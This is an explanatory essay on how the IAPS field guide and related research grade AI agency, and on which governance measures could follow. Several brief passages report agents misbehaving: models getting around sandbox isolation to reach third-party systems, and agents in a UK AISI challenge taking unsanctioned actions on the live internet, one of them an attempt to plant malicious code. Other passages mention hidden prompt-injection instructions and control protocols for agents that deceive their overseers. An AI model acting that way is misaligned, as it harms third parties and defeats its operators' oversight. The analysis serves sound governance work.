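# How the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy treats degrees of agency in governing AI agents

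## How researchers defined degrees of agency before 2025

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan think tank that studies the policy problems of advanced AI. Its research is for Congress, the US executive branch, industry, academia and civil society, according to its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*. It accepts no funding from for-profit organizations, according to its launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. In April 2025 IAPS published *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide by Jam Kraprayoon, Zoe Williams and Rida Fayyaz. Kraprayoon, the lead author, worked on public sector reform and regulation before joining IAPS, according to his Federation of American Scientists profile. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the guide in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

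Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz write in their guide that AI systems "can be more or less agentic". Three groups of researchers, all cited in the guide, had worked out this idea in 2023 and 2024. Describing agency by degrees does not require regulating it that way, and it is an open question whether IAPS takes that further step.

### Agents, scaffolding and affordances

IAPS defines an AI agent as an AI system that can achieve goals in the world on its own, with little or no explicit instruction about how to do so.

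A chatbot can suggest airlines to someone who needs to fly from Boston to Denver on Friday, and say when fares tend to drop, but the traveller still has to open a website, choose a flight and pay. A tool-using agent may run on the same language model, but it also has a web browser, the traveller's calendar and a stored payment card. After the traveller types one sentence, the agent checks the calendar, compares fares, buys a ticket and adds the flight to the calendar. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots".

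The software that lets the model do all this is its scaffolding. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) include extra prompts, memory systems, access to tools and planning mechanisms in the term. One of their examples is AutoGPT, a program that takes a high-level goal and has a language model produce reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action, in that order. The payment card is an affordance, meaning a resource or opportunity that someone has given the system for affecting the world. A newer term, "action space", has a similar meaning. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach.

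The same model can be used in a harmless product and in one that spends money. The company that deploys the model, or even the user, may determine how agentic it becomes. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out that users can add scaffolding to a model themselves.

### One rule, written two ways

Lawmakers can treat agency as a category or as a quantity. Imagine a legislature that wants to stop AI systems from buying things nobody asked for. In a categorical framing, a system either is an agent or is not, and the rule applies fully or not at all:

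> An AI agent must obtain its user's approval before every purchase.

In a graded framing, the duties tighten as the degree of agency rises:

> A system that only recommends purchases needs no approval. A system that buys from sellers its user has chosen must get approval for any purchase above $200. A system that chooses its own sellers and plans purchases over weeks must get approval for every purchase, and its operator must have someone on hand who can stop it.

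The categorical version is easier to apply and enforce. A developer can tell before launch whether the duty applies, an inspector has only one question to answer, and two inspectors looking at the same product will probably agree. But this requires a shared definition of "agent", which does not exist. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) argues that policies may rely on obsolete or incomplete definitions unless researchers say clearly what counts as an agent. In *Lost in Definition*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly complains that "agentic AI" now covers everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows, so an organization may buy a system whose capabilities and risks do not match what it expected. These are good arguments for clear definitions but weaker arguments for a single line, because a clear set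 of grades would also address the complaint.

A graded definition of agency suits systems that differ by small steps. A developer might give a chatbot a browser, then a calendar, then a payment card with a $50 limit, and then remove the limit. None of these changes obviously turns the chatbot into an agent, and wherever a legislature draws the line, two nearly identical products will fall on opposite sides. A graded definition also makes it harder for a company to avoid a rule about agents by calling its product an "assistant". If the duties depend on what the system can buy and from whom, changing the name doesn't affect them.

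That last advantage comes from writing the rule in terms of what a system can do, and a categorical rule can be written that way too ("any system that can spend money without a click from its user"). With grades, a company can also evade the rule by splitting a $900 order into five. A regulator must then measure where each product falls, which is more work than checking one condition.

A rule can combine a yes-or-no definition of agency with a graded one. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes an agent from a workflow or a prompt by whether it runs in a loop of gathering context, acting, and observing the outcome. It then grades autonomy as high or low according to how often the agent pauses for approval. A legislature could likewise use a yes-or-no test to decide who is covered and grades to decide how much the law requires of them.

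### Chan and colleagues: four characteristics

The earliest of the guide's three sources has 22 authors, many of them at the University of Cambridge or at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted researchers to anticipate harms from these systems before companies deployed them widely. They also chose the word "agency" to counter a common view that developers fully control what their systems do. Instead of defining agency as a binary property, they identified four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

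- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

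Their example is a literature review. A researcher using a search engine has to type queries, read papers, look through bibliographies and write everything up. A more agentic system would take the topic and search for related work itself, as WebGPT, a language model that browses the web, could already do to some extent. This would save the researcher effort, but they could no longer specify which papers were relevant.

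Chan and colleagues propose no scale or cut-off for agency, and they do not weigh the four characteristics against each other. Their account can therefore rank two systems with confidence only when one is at least as high as the other on all four. For example, it gives no way to rank a system that plans for months but only gives advice against one that acts directly but only a step at a time. They do treat agency as binary when they discuss factory robots, though. Many of these robots run without an operator but affect only the product they are making, and Chan and colleagues write that such robots "are autonomous but do not have agency".

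Chan and colleagues also noted that agency can emerge without a designer intending it, which is a problem for any permanent classification of systems. Adding "let's think step-by-step" to a prompt greatly improved language models' sequential reasoning, which helps with long tasks. A regulator who classified a model at launch could miss a change like that. They also noted that the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, set its regulatory tiers by the type of data use and the deployment setting. Those tiers track the risk of a use rather than the agency of a system.

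### Shavit and colleagues: "agenticness"

OpenAI's contribution was a white paper from December 2023, which the guide's authors date to 2024. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define a system's degree of "agenticness" as how far it can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. They break this into four components and give an example of each:

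- **Goal complexity:** how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about both programming and law has more of it than one that merely sorts texts into those two subjects.
- **Environmental complexity:** how complex the settings are in which the system can succeed, counting such things as long time horizons, several stakeholders and multiple external tools. An expert at any board game beats an expert at chess alone.
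- **Adaptability:** how well it reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff are ahead of automated rule-based systems here.
- **Independent execution:** how far it can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of this than a traditional car.

Of the guide's three sources, this paper rejects a categorical framing most explicitly. It says there is "no clear line" between agents and systems like GPT-4, and it calls agenticness "a property rather than a category". It reserves the label "agentic AI systems" for those with a high degree of agenticness, without specifying how high. It also says that developers add tools and scaffolding to language models to increase their "scores" on the dimensions of agenticness (web browsing helps with adaptability, for instance), but it doesn't provide a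 way to score them.

They also come closest to connecting degrees of agency with rules, because they expect that more agentic systems may need additional precautions. Their clearest example is that a deployer can hard-code a restriction on some action, but a more agentic system might get around it by persuading someone by email to take the action instead. To prevent this, the deployer would also need strong network controls and monitored channels.

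Even so, Shavit and colleagues do not say which precautions apply to which degree of agency. Much of their advice varies with the stakes of a particular action, such as requiring approval for a large, irreversible financial transaction. They also judge that many or all of their practices would apply under other definitions of agency. If so, the practices do not depend much on the graded definition.

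*The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* describes how a nonprofit advocacy group still borrowed the definition from OpenAI and paired it with its own measure, "agentiality", for how far a system is actually authorized to represent its user. People working in public policy soon cited the two together. OpenAI's components don't cover this authorization, and a very capable agent may have none from the person it claims to act for.

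### Kapoor and colleagues: a survey of definitions

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, came to the question from a different direction. They are Princeton researchers whose subject is benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare agents. They point out that textbooks traditionally define an agent as anything that perceives and acts upon its environment, so that a thermostat would qualify. Many researchers who write about systems built on language models treat agency as a spectrum instead, and Kapoor and colleagues agree. They decline to add another definition and collect the factors in existing ones into three clusters:

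- **Environment and goals:** systems are more agentic if they operate in more complex environments, or pursue complex goals without instruction on how.
- **User interface and supervision:** systems are more agentic if users can instruct them in natural language and if they need less supervision.
- **System design:** systems are more agentic if they use tools or planning, or if a language model directs the order of their steps.

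System design is the new cluster, and the only one that concerns how developers built a system rather than what it does. An inspector could check it from the code. However, it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a system is, because a program with a planning module may do only harmless tasks, such as sorting files.

Kapoor and colleagues explain supervision in more detail, using the example of a data analyst. At one end, the analyst asks a chatbot for help with debugging and checks every answer. Further along, an agent writes and runs code for some charts, and the analyst steps in only if something looks wrong. At the far end, the analyst gives an agent a set of home sales, asks how a swimming pool affects a property's value, and leaves the method to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues criticize existing tests for mostly covering the two ends. The middle matters because a little human help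 can greatly change results. In one experiment they cite, simple feedback raised GPT-4's performance on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. A regulator who tested an agent only on its own could badly misjudge what it does with human help.

Kapoor and colleagues set out four levels of generality for benchmarks, from those limited to one narrow task up to those that span different domains. They use the levels to decide what test material developers should not see in advance, and they do not provide a scale of agency or a cut-off either.

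### High and low degrees without a threshold

Alan Chan, the lead author of the 2023 paper, returned to the subject a year later with other colleagues, in a paper about measures such as agent identifiers and activity logs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues combine the four earlier characteristics into one definition, in which a system has more agency the more it pursues long-term goals by acting on the world itself, without people stepping in or spelling out the method. An agent is a system with a "relatively high degree of agency". Image classifiers have a relatively low degree, and foundation models (the general-purpose models underneath products like ChatGPT) are not agents by themselves. This is a practical compromise, since it keeps the spectrum and still lets readers call some systems agents. But "relatively high" would do little to help a company work out whether a law applied to it.

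Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) later proposed finer steps. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* sets out gradations for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and combines them into "agentic profiles" for different kinds of agent. The paper appeared in April 2025, the same month as the IAPS guide.

The guide's three sources overlap a good deal, as the table below shows. All three include freedom from human supervision in some form, but only Chan and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a separate trait. Some of the overlap comes from borrowing, since Shavit and colleagues cite the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues, and Kapoor and colleagues cite both. The agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

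| What makes a system more agentic | Chan and colleagues (2023) | Shavit and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with little human supervision | Directness of impact | Independent execution | User interface and supervision |
| Needs little instruction on how | Underspecification | In the general description, not a component | Environment and goals |
| Works over long periods | Long-term planning | Part of environmental complexity | Environment and goals |
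| Pursues complex goals | No | Goal complexity | Environment and goals |
| Handles complex settings | No | Environmental complexity | Environment and goals |
| Copes with the unexpected | No | Adaptability | Environment and goals |
| Acts toward a quantifiable objective | Goal-directedness | No | No |
| Takes instructions in natural language | No | No | User interface and supervision |
| Uses tools | No | Part of environmental complexity | System design |
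| Scale or cut-off for agency | Neither | Neither | Neither |

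## The 2025 field guide's definition of an agent and its limits

*AI Agent Governance* treats agency as a matter of degree. Immediately after defining an agent, Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz add that systems can be "more or less agentic". Without that addition, the definition could serve in a categorical rule that separates systems that achieve goals autonomously from those that do not.

The field guide gives image classifiers, which label pictures, as an example of relatively low agency, and OpenAI's Operator, which can use a web browser for its user, as an example of relatively more. Few people would dispute that ranking. The guide has no examples from the middle of the range, where a legislature would have more trouble. One such product would be an email program that drafts replies and sends them unless its user objects within an hour.

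### The three traits

Kraprayoon and colleagues condensed the earlier lists by Chan, Shavit, Kapoor and their colleagues into three traits that make a system more agentic:

- **Goal and environmental complexity:** it can pursue goals that are more complex, more long-term and less concrete, and it can work in more open-ended and complicated settings.
- **Directness of impact:** it can act without a human in between, instead of only giving its user information.
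- **Adaptability:** it can cope with the unexpected.

The first trait combines several properties that can vary separately. A program that keeps a server room below 25 degrees for five years has a long-term goal, but a simple and precise one. A chess program has a difficult goal in a very orderly environment. Anyone rating these programs would have to decide how much each part of the trait counts, which the field guide doesn't specify.

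The field guide is about software agents built on foundation models. The model acts as a "controller", which decides what to do next and directs the scaffolding around it. Language models make good controllers, according to the guide, because they understand ordinary language and have broad general knowledge. The guide acknowledges that other kinds of agent have existed for decades, including programs that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level.

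Such an agent has four components. Suppose one is preparing a company's tax return. Reasoning and planning let it split the return into steps and revise the ones that go wrong. Memory lets it keep track of the current figures and look up last year's return in a database. Tool use lets it open the accounting software and file the form. Multi-agent collaboration lets it hand the payroll section to a second agent. The field guide does not count these components toward a system's degree of agency.

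### Adding up the traits

The guide has no scale for the traits, no weights for combining them and no threshold above which a system counts as highly agentic. The example below uses illustrative scores, which do not come from IAPS, to show how the weights could affect the result.

A hypothetical trading bot buys and sells one company's shares by a fixed rule. It places its own orders but cannot handle new market conditions. A hypothetical research assistant takes a vague question, works on it for days and finds an alternative when a source is unavailable. It only writes reports, and its user decides what to do with them. Each system gets a score from 1 to 3 on each trait.

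| | Trading bot | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and environmental complexity | 1 | 3 |
| Directness of impact | 3 | 1 |
| Adaptability | 1 | 2 |
| Total with equal weights | 5 | 6 |
| Total with directness doubled | 8 | 7 |

The research assistant is more agentic at equal weights, but doubling the weight on directness makes the trading bot more agentic. A law with stricter duties for the more agentic system would therefore burden a different company depending on the weights, which the guide leaves open. A small disagreement over scores could also change the result. If a second inspector gave the assistant 1 for adaptability, the two systems would tie at equal weights.

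The right weights depend on what the rule is for. A regulator trying to prevent unauthorized transactions should give the most weight to directness, while one worried that people cannot check an agent's work should give more weight to the complexity of its goals. It may be better not to calculate a total. The regulator could require approval for purchases whenever directness is high, and outside review whenever goals are complex, so that each duty depends on the trait that makes it necessary.

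### Agents and "chatbot-style" systems

After the definition, the guide mostly treats agents as a separate category. Kraprayoon and colleagues repeatedly contrast them with "chatbot-style" systems, and each of their five groups of interventions has a passage headed "Why is this different for agents?". They also refer to "non-agent AI systems", which would be hard to identify if agency were purely a matter of degree.

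Still, most of what they write under these headings is about degree. Agents give attackers more ways in because they connect to more tools. They may take several consequential actions before a human notices. They run for longer, so they are more likely to meet situations unlike those in their training. These points apply more strongly to a system with ten tools than to one with two. Replacing "agents" with "more agentic systems" in these passages would change their meaning very little, which suggests that the categorical language is mostly shorthand.

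The guide's list of accidents involving "simpler or less general agents" is harder to explain that way. It includes an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. (A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.) The chatbot only gave advice, so it ranks low on directness. It is a weak agent if agency is a matter of degree, but not an agent at all if agents and chatbots are different things, and the guide uses both framings. The list also includes a fatal Tesla crash in 2022, although the guide says elsewhere that the foundation-model agents it covers can only do tasks in the digital world.

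This looseness does little harm in an introduction to the field, but it would cause problems in a statute. If a law required every agent to have a unique ID, a possibility the field guide mentions, an airline would need to know whether the law covered its chatbot. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, addresses this by setting three minimum requirements and grading only the systems that meet them. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through plans with several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. A basic chatbot doesn't meet these requirements, but one that remembers its user and books appointments might well do so. Even with these requirements, then, "chatbot" would be a poor name for the systems that don't qualify as agents.

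The three traits also describe one system at a time, while several of the risks in the guide come from many agents interacting. Kraprayoon and colleagues cite simulations with two self-driving cars, one following American yielding conventions and the other Indian ones. Both were programmed to drive safely, yet they crashed 77.5% of the time. Scoring each car separately would not have revealed the problem. The guide also warns of "hyperswitching", in which AI assistants move millions of customers to a slightly cheaper provider at once, with effects like a bank run's. Each assistant might be doing something simple that its user had approved. To anticipate this, a regulator would need to know how many agents are running and how similarly they behave, which a system's degree of agency does not show.

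### Agency, capability and affordances

Kraprayoon and colleagues attribute the added risk of agents to both capabilities, meaning what a system is able to do, and affordances. They point out that an agent's affordances determine which of its capabilities it can use. For example, a model that is good at investing cannot lose anyone's savings until someone connects it to an account.

Of the guide's three traits, adaptability and much of complexity are capabilities, while directness depends largely on affordances. If a company connected the research assistant to a brokerage account, its directness could rise from 1 to 3 in an afternoon with no change to the model. A single agency score would rise without showing whether a capability or an affordance had changed, even though the remedies differ. A bank can close an account quickly, but removing a capability may require the developer to retrain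 the model.

The guide's performance figures measure capability, and they are now out of date because Kraprayoon and colleagues compiled most of them in December 2024. They reported that agents did about as well as people on tasks that take a person around 30 minutes, but completed under 20% of tasks that take an hour or more. On WebArena, a test of using websites, the best agent succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 78% for people. They also cited a finding that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every seven months.

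METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses task length as its main measure of progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. A limit of one hour in April 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about three hours by March 2026. That month, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contain few very long tasks, but even the low end is well above three hours.

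Agents are much less reliable than you might infer from the 12-hour figure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May 2026 that the horizon for 80% success was only about an hour and a half. METR also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so the long horizons are somewhat inflated. But it thought companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more at 50% success.

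In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which includes longer and more open-ended tasks. It concludes that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes continued exponential progress on some capabilities, with weaker results where the work requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. So by late 2026 agents can often finish software work that would take an expert more than a working day, at least when a computer can check the result, but they are worse at deciding what is worth doing.

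A long time horizon does not by itself make a system highly agentic, because a model in a chat window with no tools has very little direct impact. The figures still show how quickly a threshold based on capability could go out of date. A law written in April 2025 that imposed special duties on agents able to handle one-hour tasks would have covered only the most advanced systems at the time, but many ordinary products a year later.

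### Profiles over four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel supply the scales that the guide lacks. They rate each system from 0 to 5 on each of their four dimensions and do not combine the ratings into a total. Efficacy is how much a system can affect its environment. They worked out four profiles:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
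| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can only affect a Go board. Because the ratings stay separate, a regulator can attach each duty to the dimension it concerns without deciding how much weight each dimension deserves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a system with an autonomy of 1 may need only periodic review, while one with an autonomy of 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for humans to override it. Efficacy would determine how strict the safety requirements are. Goal complexity would affect how evaluators check that the system is doing what people intended, and generality would help decide whether to write rules for one sector or for many. These separate ratings are much closer to graded regulation than the guide's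 definition.

But this would require the regulator to make four assessments of every product, and there is no settled way to do any of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the metrics need more work. They also note that new tools or a new deployment can change a profile, so they see a case for regular reassessment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale has a further problem for the software agents that IAPS writes about. The scale combines the size of a system's impact with its type of environment, which can be simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment the system affects the real world only through people, and in a physical one it handles tangible objects. A trading bot that moves real money without a human in between doesn't fit properly into any of these types. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use automated trading to show why efficacy matters, so the omission looks like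 an oversight that a fourth type could fix.

### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, has a single scale. Its authors define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user, and they name five levels after what is left for the user to do:

1. **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
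2. **Collaborator:** both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
5. **Observer:** the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

The authors separate autonomy from agency, which they take to be the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. Developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, so a regulator could require a medical agent to operate at level 3 without asking anyone to build a weaker model. To make such limits enforceable,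 the authors propose "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue after testing an agent to certify the highest level at which it may operate.

That outside body would have to test each agent privately and review it again whenever its model, tools or environment changed. The level is also a poor measure of the stakes, since the unattended calculator could be at level 5 and still be harmless. The difference between levels 4 and 5 depends on users paying attention. The authors worry about "rubber stamping", and a user who approves every request without reading it is hardly more than an observer.

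Their proposed test is also flawed because it would partly measure capability, which the authors wanted to keep separate. Evaluators would give the agent a set of tasks without help, add more help each round until it succeeded, and assign a level based on how much it needed. A more capable model would need less help and get a higher level, even if its developer had designed it to consult the user just as often.

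### Definitions written by governments

CSIS objects that industry is setting the initial definition of an agent. It wants the US government to create its own classification based on capabilities, beginning with defense agencies. For each system, officials would record where it fits in a workflow, what it can start without approval, whether it works with people or other agents, and who is responsible when it acts. They would also record how earlier design choices shape its outputs and which human routines it disrupts.

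Despite the label, most of these questions concern authority and responsibility more than capability. Two military headquarters could classify the same planning software differently because one lets it issue orders and the other only lets it draft them. This approach mainly adds responsibility, since neither the guide's traits nor the other two scales cover who answers for an agent's actions. CSIS also links its classification to graded duties. High-autonomy agents that use tools and touch critical systems would have to undergo realistic scenarios and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Low-autonomy advisory tools could face lighter requirements.

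However, CSIS does not say where high autonomy begins, and six written answers are not enough to rank systems. Officials would also have to reclassify the same product for every organization that used it. The Pentagon can make vendors do much of this paperwork as a condition of sale, but a consumer regulator has no such contract and would have to collect the answers from every business that deployed an agent.

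A government definition doesn't necessarily settle what an agent is, either. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Singapore's framework defines agentic AI as systems that plan over several steps "using AI agents", but still lacks a generally acceptable definition of an agent.

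## The interventions the field guide proposes

*AI Agent Governance* lists 20 examples of "agent interventions", meaning measures that prevent, mitigate or manage risks from agents. Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz collected them from published research and expert interviews, and arranged them by purpose. They graded only some of the 20.

### Model, system and ecosystem

Technical measures can apply at three layers. Suppose criminals send fake invoices to a company whose agent pays its bills.

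- **Model:** the developer trains the underlying model to be suspicious when a supplier's bank details suddenly change.
- **System:** the company changes the scaffolding so that the agent can only pay accounts on an approved list.
- **Ecosystem:** the bank holds an agent's first payment to any new account for a day.

The company can edit its list in minutes, but it usually has to rely on the developer to retrain the model. The bank can protect customers whose agents are badly built. A chatbot that only gives advice offers fewer opportunities to intervene, because it never deals with the bank.

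Kraprayoon and colleagues put policy and legal interventions in a separate group. These are rules, norms and ways of holding people accountable, such as a law that requires the bank to hold the payment.

### Five purposes

Alignment measures are meant to make an agent act as its principal (the person or company it works for) intends, and to give people good reason to trust that it will. Developers would do most of this work while training the model, though users of an open model can change the result by training it further. One example is giving an agent the same attitude to risk as its user. In a fictional scenario in the guide, a graphic designer tells a financial agent that he prefers steady growth. When the stock market surges, the agent offers him a balanced portfolio with only a few growth stocks.

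Kraprayoon and colleagues doubt that the main training method will work as well for more powerful agents, because it relies on people rating a model's outputs, and the outputs of long, complex tasks are harder to rate. They also cite evidence that models trained to refuse harmful requests in a chat window often stop refusing when they run as agents.

Control measures limit what an agent can do if alignment fails or an attacker hijacks it. The companies that deploy agents are mainly responsible for these measures, along with service providers, who can refuse agents access to their infrastructure. Users sometimes approve actions too. One measure is rollback infrastructure, which would let people undo an agent's actions much as banks void fraudulent transactions. Others are shutdown mechanisms, restrictions on tools, and control protocols, which are procedures for deploying an agent safely even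 if it is trying to deceive its overseers.

The guide's shutdown example is a weak illustration of control. In it, an agent that moderates a forum detects that it is flagging unusually many posts, pauses itself and alerts the human moderators. This works for an unintended error, but a hijacked agent might not report itself, so the off switch should be somewhere the agent can't reach.

Visibility measures let people see and understand what agents do. Developers can test for capabilities, deployers can keep activity logs, and tool providers can see the requests agents send them. Regulators could use this information to enforce rules. An agent ID could list the agent's function, its developer, its behavior in tests and any past incidents. In the guide's story, a freelance writer receives a persuasive email from an apparent client, clicks an icon in the header and learns that a marketing agent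 sent it. A scammer would leave out the icon, so IDs are more useful for tracing legitimate agents than for exposing dishonest ones.

Security and robustness measures protect agents from attackers and keep them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page for an agent to read. The guide does not assign this work to anyone, but most of it would fall to developers and deployers. One of the guide's examples is sandboxing, in which an agent runs in an isolated environment that checks whatever goes in or out. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) recounts how isolation failed in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models got around the controls and reached third-party systems.

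An agent can also do harm without escaping its sandbox. Bhushan describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The sandbox worked as designed, but it let the agents do more than their operators wanted. Deployers therefore need to restrict particular actions as well as isolate the agent.

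The last category, societal integration, covers ways to fit agents into existing political, economic and legal systems over the long term. Legislatures, courts and standards bodies would do much of this. They might decide who pays when an agent causes harm, or set up schemes that give everyone access to agents so that the benefits do not all go to the agents' owners.

### Which measures vary with the degree of agency

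The five categories do not show which measures would be stricter for a more agentic system. The table below regroups some of the guide's examples by what determines how they apply. This grouping does not come from IAPS.

| What determines how the measure applies | Examples in the guide |
|---|---|
| Whether the system is an agent | A legal requirement that all agent systems have a unique ID |
| How the developer built it | Reports on design decisions, for agents with reinforcement learning components |
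| The risk of the activity | The level of detail in activity logs |
| Affordances | Human sign-off above a transaction limit; a timeout after a set period or number of actions |
| A dangerous capability | Access in stages to agents that can find unknown software flaws |

The ID requirement is categorical, because the duty would be the same for a simple agent as for a very powerful one.

Log detail is graded, but by the risk of the activity and by privacy concerns. These can conflict, because risky activities are often private. If an agent schedules chemotherapy, investigators will want a full record of any mistake, while the patient may want very few people to see it. Kraprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that visibility and control may conflict with privacy and security. A regulator could require detailed logs of such activities and strictly limit who may read them, although the logs could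 still be stolen.

The guide illustrates staged access with a hypothetical agent called Zer0, which finds software flaws that nobody has yet fixed. Vetted cybersecurity experts use it first, to protect critical infrastructure. After a set period for fixing flaws, other security researchers get access under strict agreements, and later the public gets a version with some functions disabled. Access depends on who the user is and how much time defenders have had. Zer0 would need these restrictions even if it only wrote reports and took no direct action. IAPS later developed staged access into its differential access framework.

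None of the 20 interventions becomes stricter as a system scores higher on any of the guide's three traits. Some instead lower a trait. Human sign-off reduces directness of impact, because a person must approve an action, such as a purchase, before the agent takes it. A timeout makes it harder for an agent to pursue a long-term goal. A legislature could use measures like these to limit how agentically a system behaves in a particular setting, without first measuring how agentic it is.

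IAPS connects degrees of agency with risk. Its one-line summary of *AI Agent Governance* mentions "novel and enhanced risks posed by more agentic systems", and the guide calls for research into how risks change with an agent's capabilities and affordances. That research could help a regulator decide where graded duties should begin.

### A transaction limit with figures

Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that best-practice guidance could forbid agents to make financial transactions above a given limit without human sign-off. They do not propose a figure. Suppose a regulator issued these rules for businesses, with amounts invented for illustration:

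- An agent may make payments of up to $500 on its own.
- One employee must approve any larger payment, and two must approve any payment above $5,000.
- An employee must also approve any payment that would take the day's unapproved total above $1,500.

A bakery's purchasing agent spends $320 on flour and $450 on boxes without approval, a total of $770. A $680 oven repair needs one employee's approval, so it does not count toward that total. The agent then orders $1,800 of almonds, which the seller bills in four payments of $450. The first payment raises the unapproved total to $1,220 and goes through. The second would raise the total to $1,670, so an employee has to review that payment.

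Without the daily cap, all four payments would have gone through. A hijacked agent could also have made 40 payments of $500 and lost $20,000 in minutes. With the cap, a bakery that checks its account once a week can lose at most $10,500 in unapproved payments (seven days at $1,500). The cap has to cover the whole account, because three agents with separate caps could spend $4,500 a day.

Under these rules, oversight increases with the amount at stake, but nobody has to score the agent. A simple script that reorders flour and a sophisticated agent that negotiates with suppliers face the same limits, because either could waste the same amount of money. If the bakery upgrades its agent, the regulator does not have to reassess it.

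The amount of a payment, however, is a poor measure of other harms. An agent could delete the bakery's customer list or commit it to a two-year contract without paying anyone that day. Separate rules could require approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The right limit also depends on the business, since $500 is significant for a bakery but trivial for an airline. The rules also do not stop a more capable agent from persuading employees to approve a bad payment.

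### What the guide asks of policymakers

*AI Agent Governance* is a survey of options and does not contain a draft statute. Although Kraprayoon and colleagues call it "vital" to implement both technical and policy interventions, they describe their examples as "largely untested" and say that much more research is necessary. They discuss four legal changes in some detail:

- **Liability:** lawmakers would decide how to divide responsibility among the people who design, deploy and use an agent.
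- **Law-following agents:** regulation could require developers to align agents with a specific set of laws, so that an agent does not treat the law as an obstacle to its user's goals.
- **Hybrid licensing:** fields such as law, medicine and finance might certify both human practitioners and the agents they use.
- **Multi-agent testing:** tests before deployment might expand from single models to simulations with several agents.

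Liability is the most developed of these, but the guide does not settle its hardest problem, which is who should be liable for harm that no one could have foreseen. Liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, and agents may behave in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended. In the guide's story, an advertising agent places a financial product's ads on extremist websites because of an "unforeseen flaw", and investigators hold the developer primarily responsible for inadequate testing. That seems fair if better tests would have revealed the flaw, but the story does not show who should pay if no reasonable test would have.

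Kraprayoon and colleagues treat the liability problem as one of degree. Product liability works best when harm can be clearly traced to a product's design. This is harder when an agent makes hundreds of connected decisions over a long period, though they consider the difficulty "conceptually similar" to the one courts already face with other AI systems. This similarity is a reason to adapt existing law rather than write a separate code for agents. Better logs would also help courts, and Kraprayoon and colleagues note that liability is more feasible alongside technical transparency.

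The licensing and testing proposals are less definite. Kraprayoon and colleagues raise multi-agent testing as a question and say only that licensing "may" need to change. They don't specify the degree of agency at which either new duty would begin.

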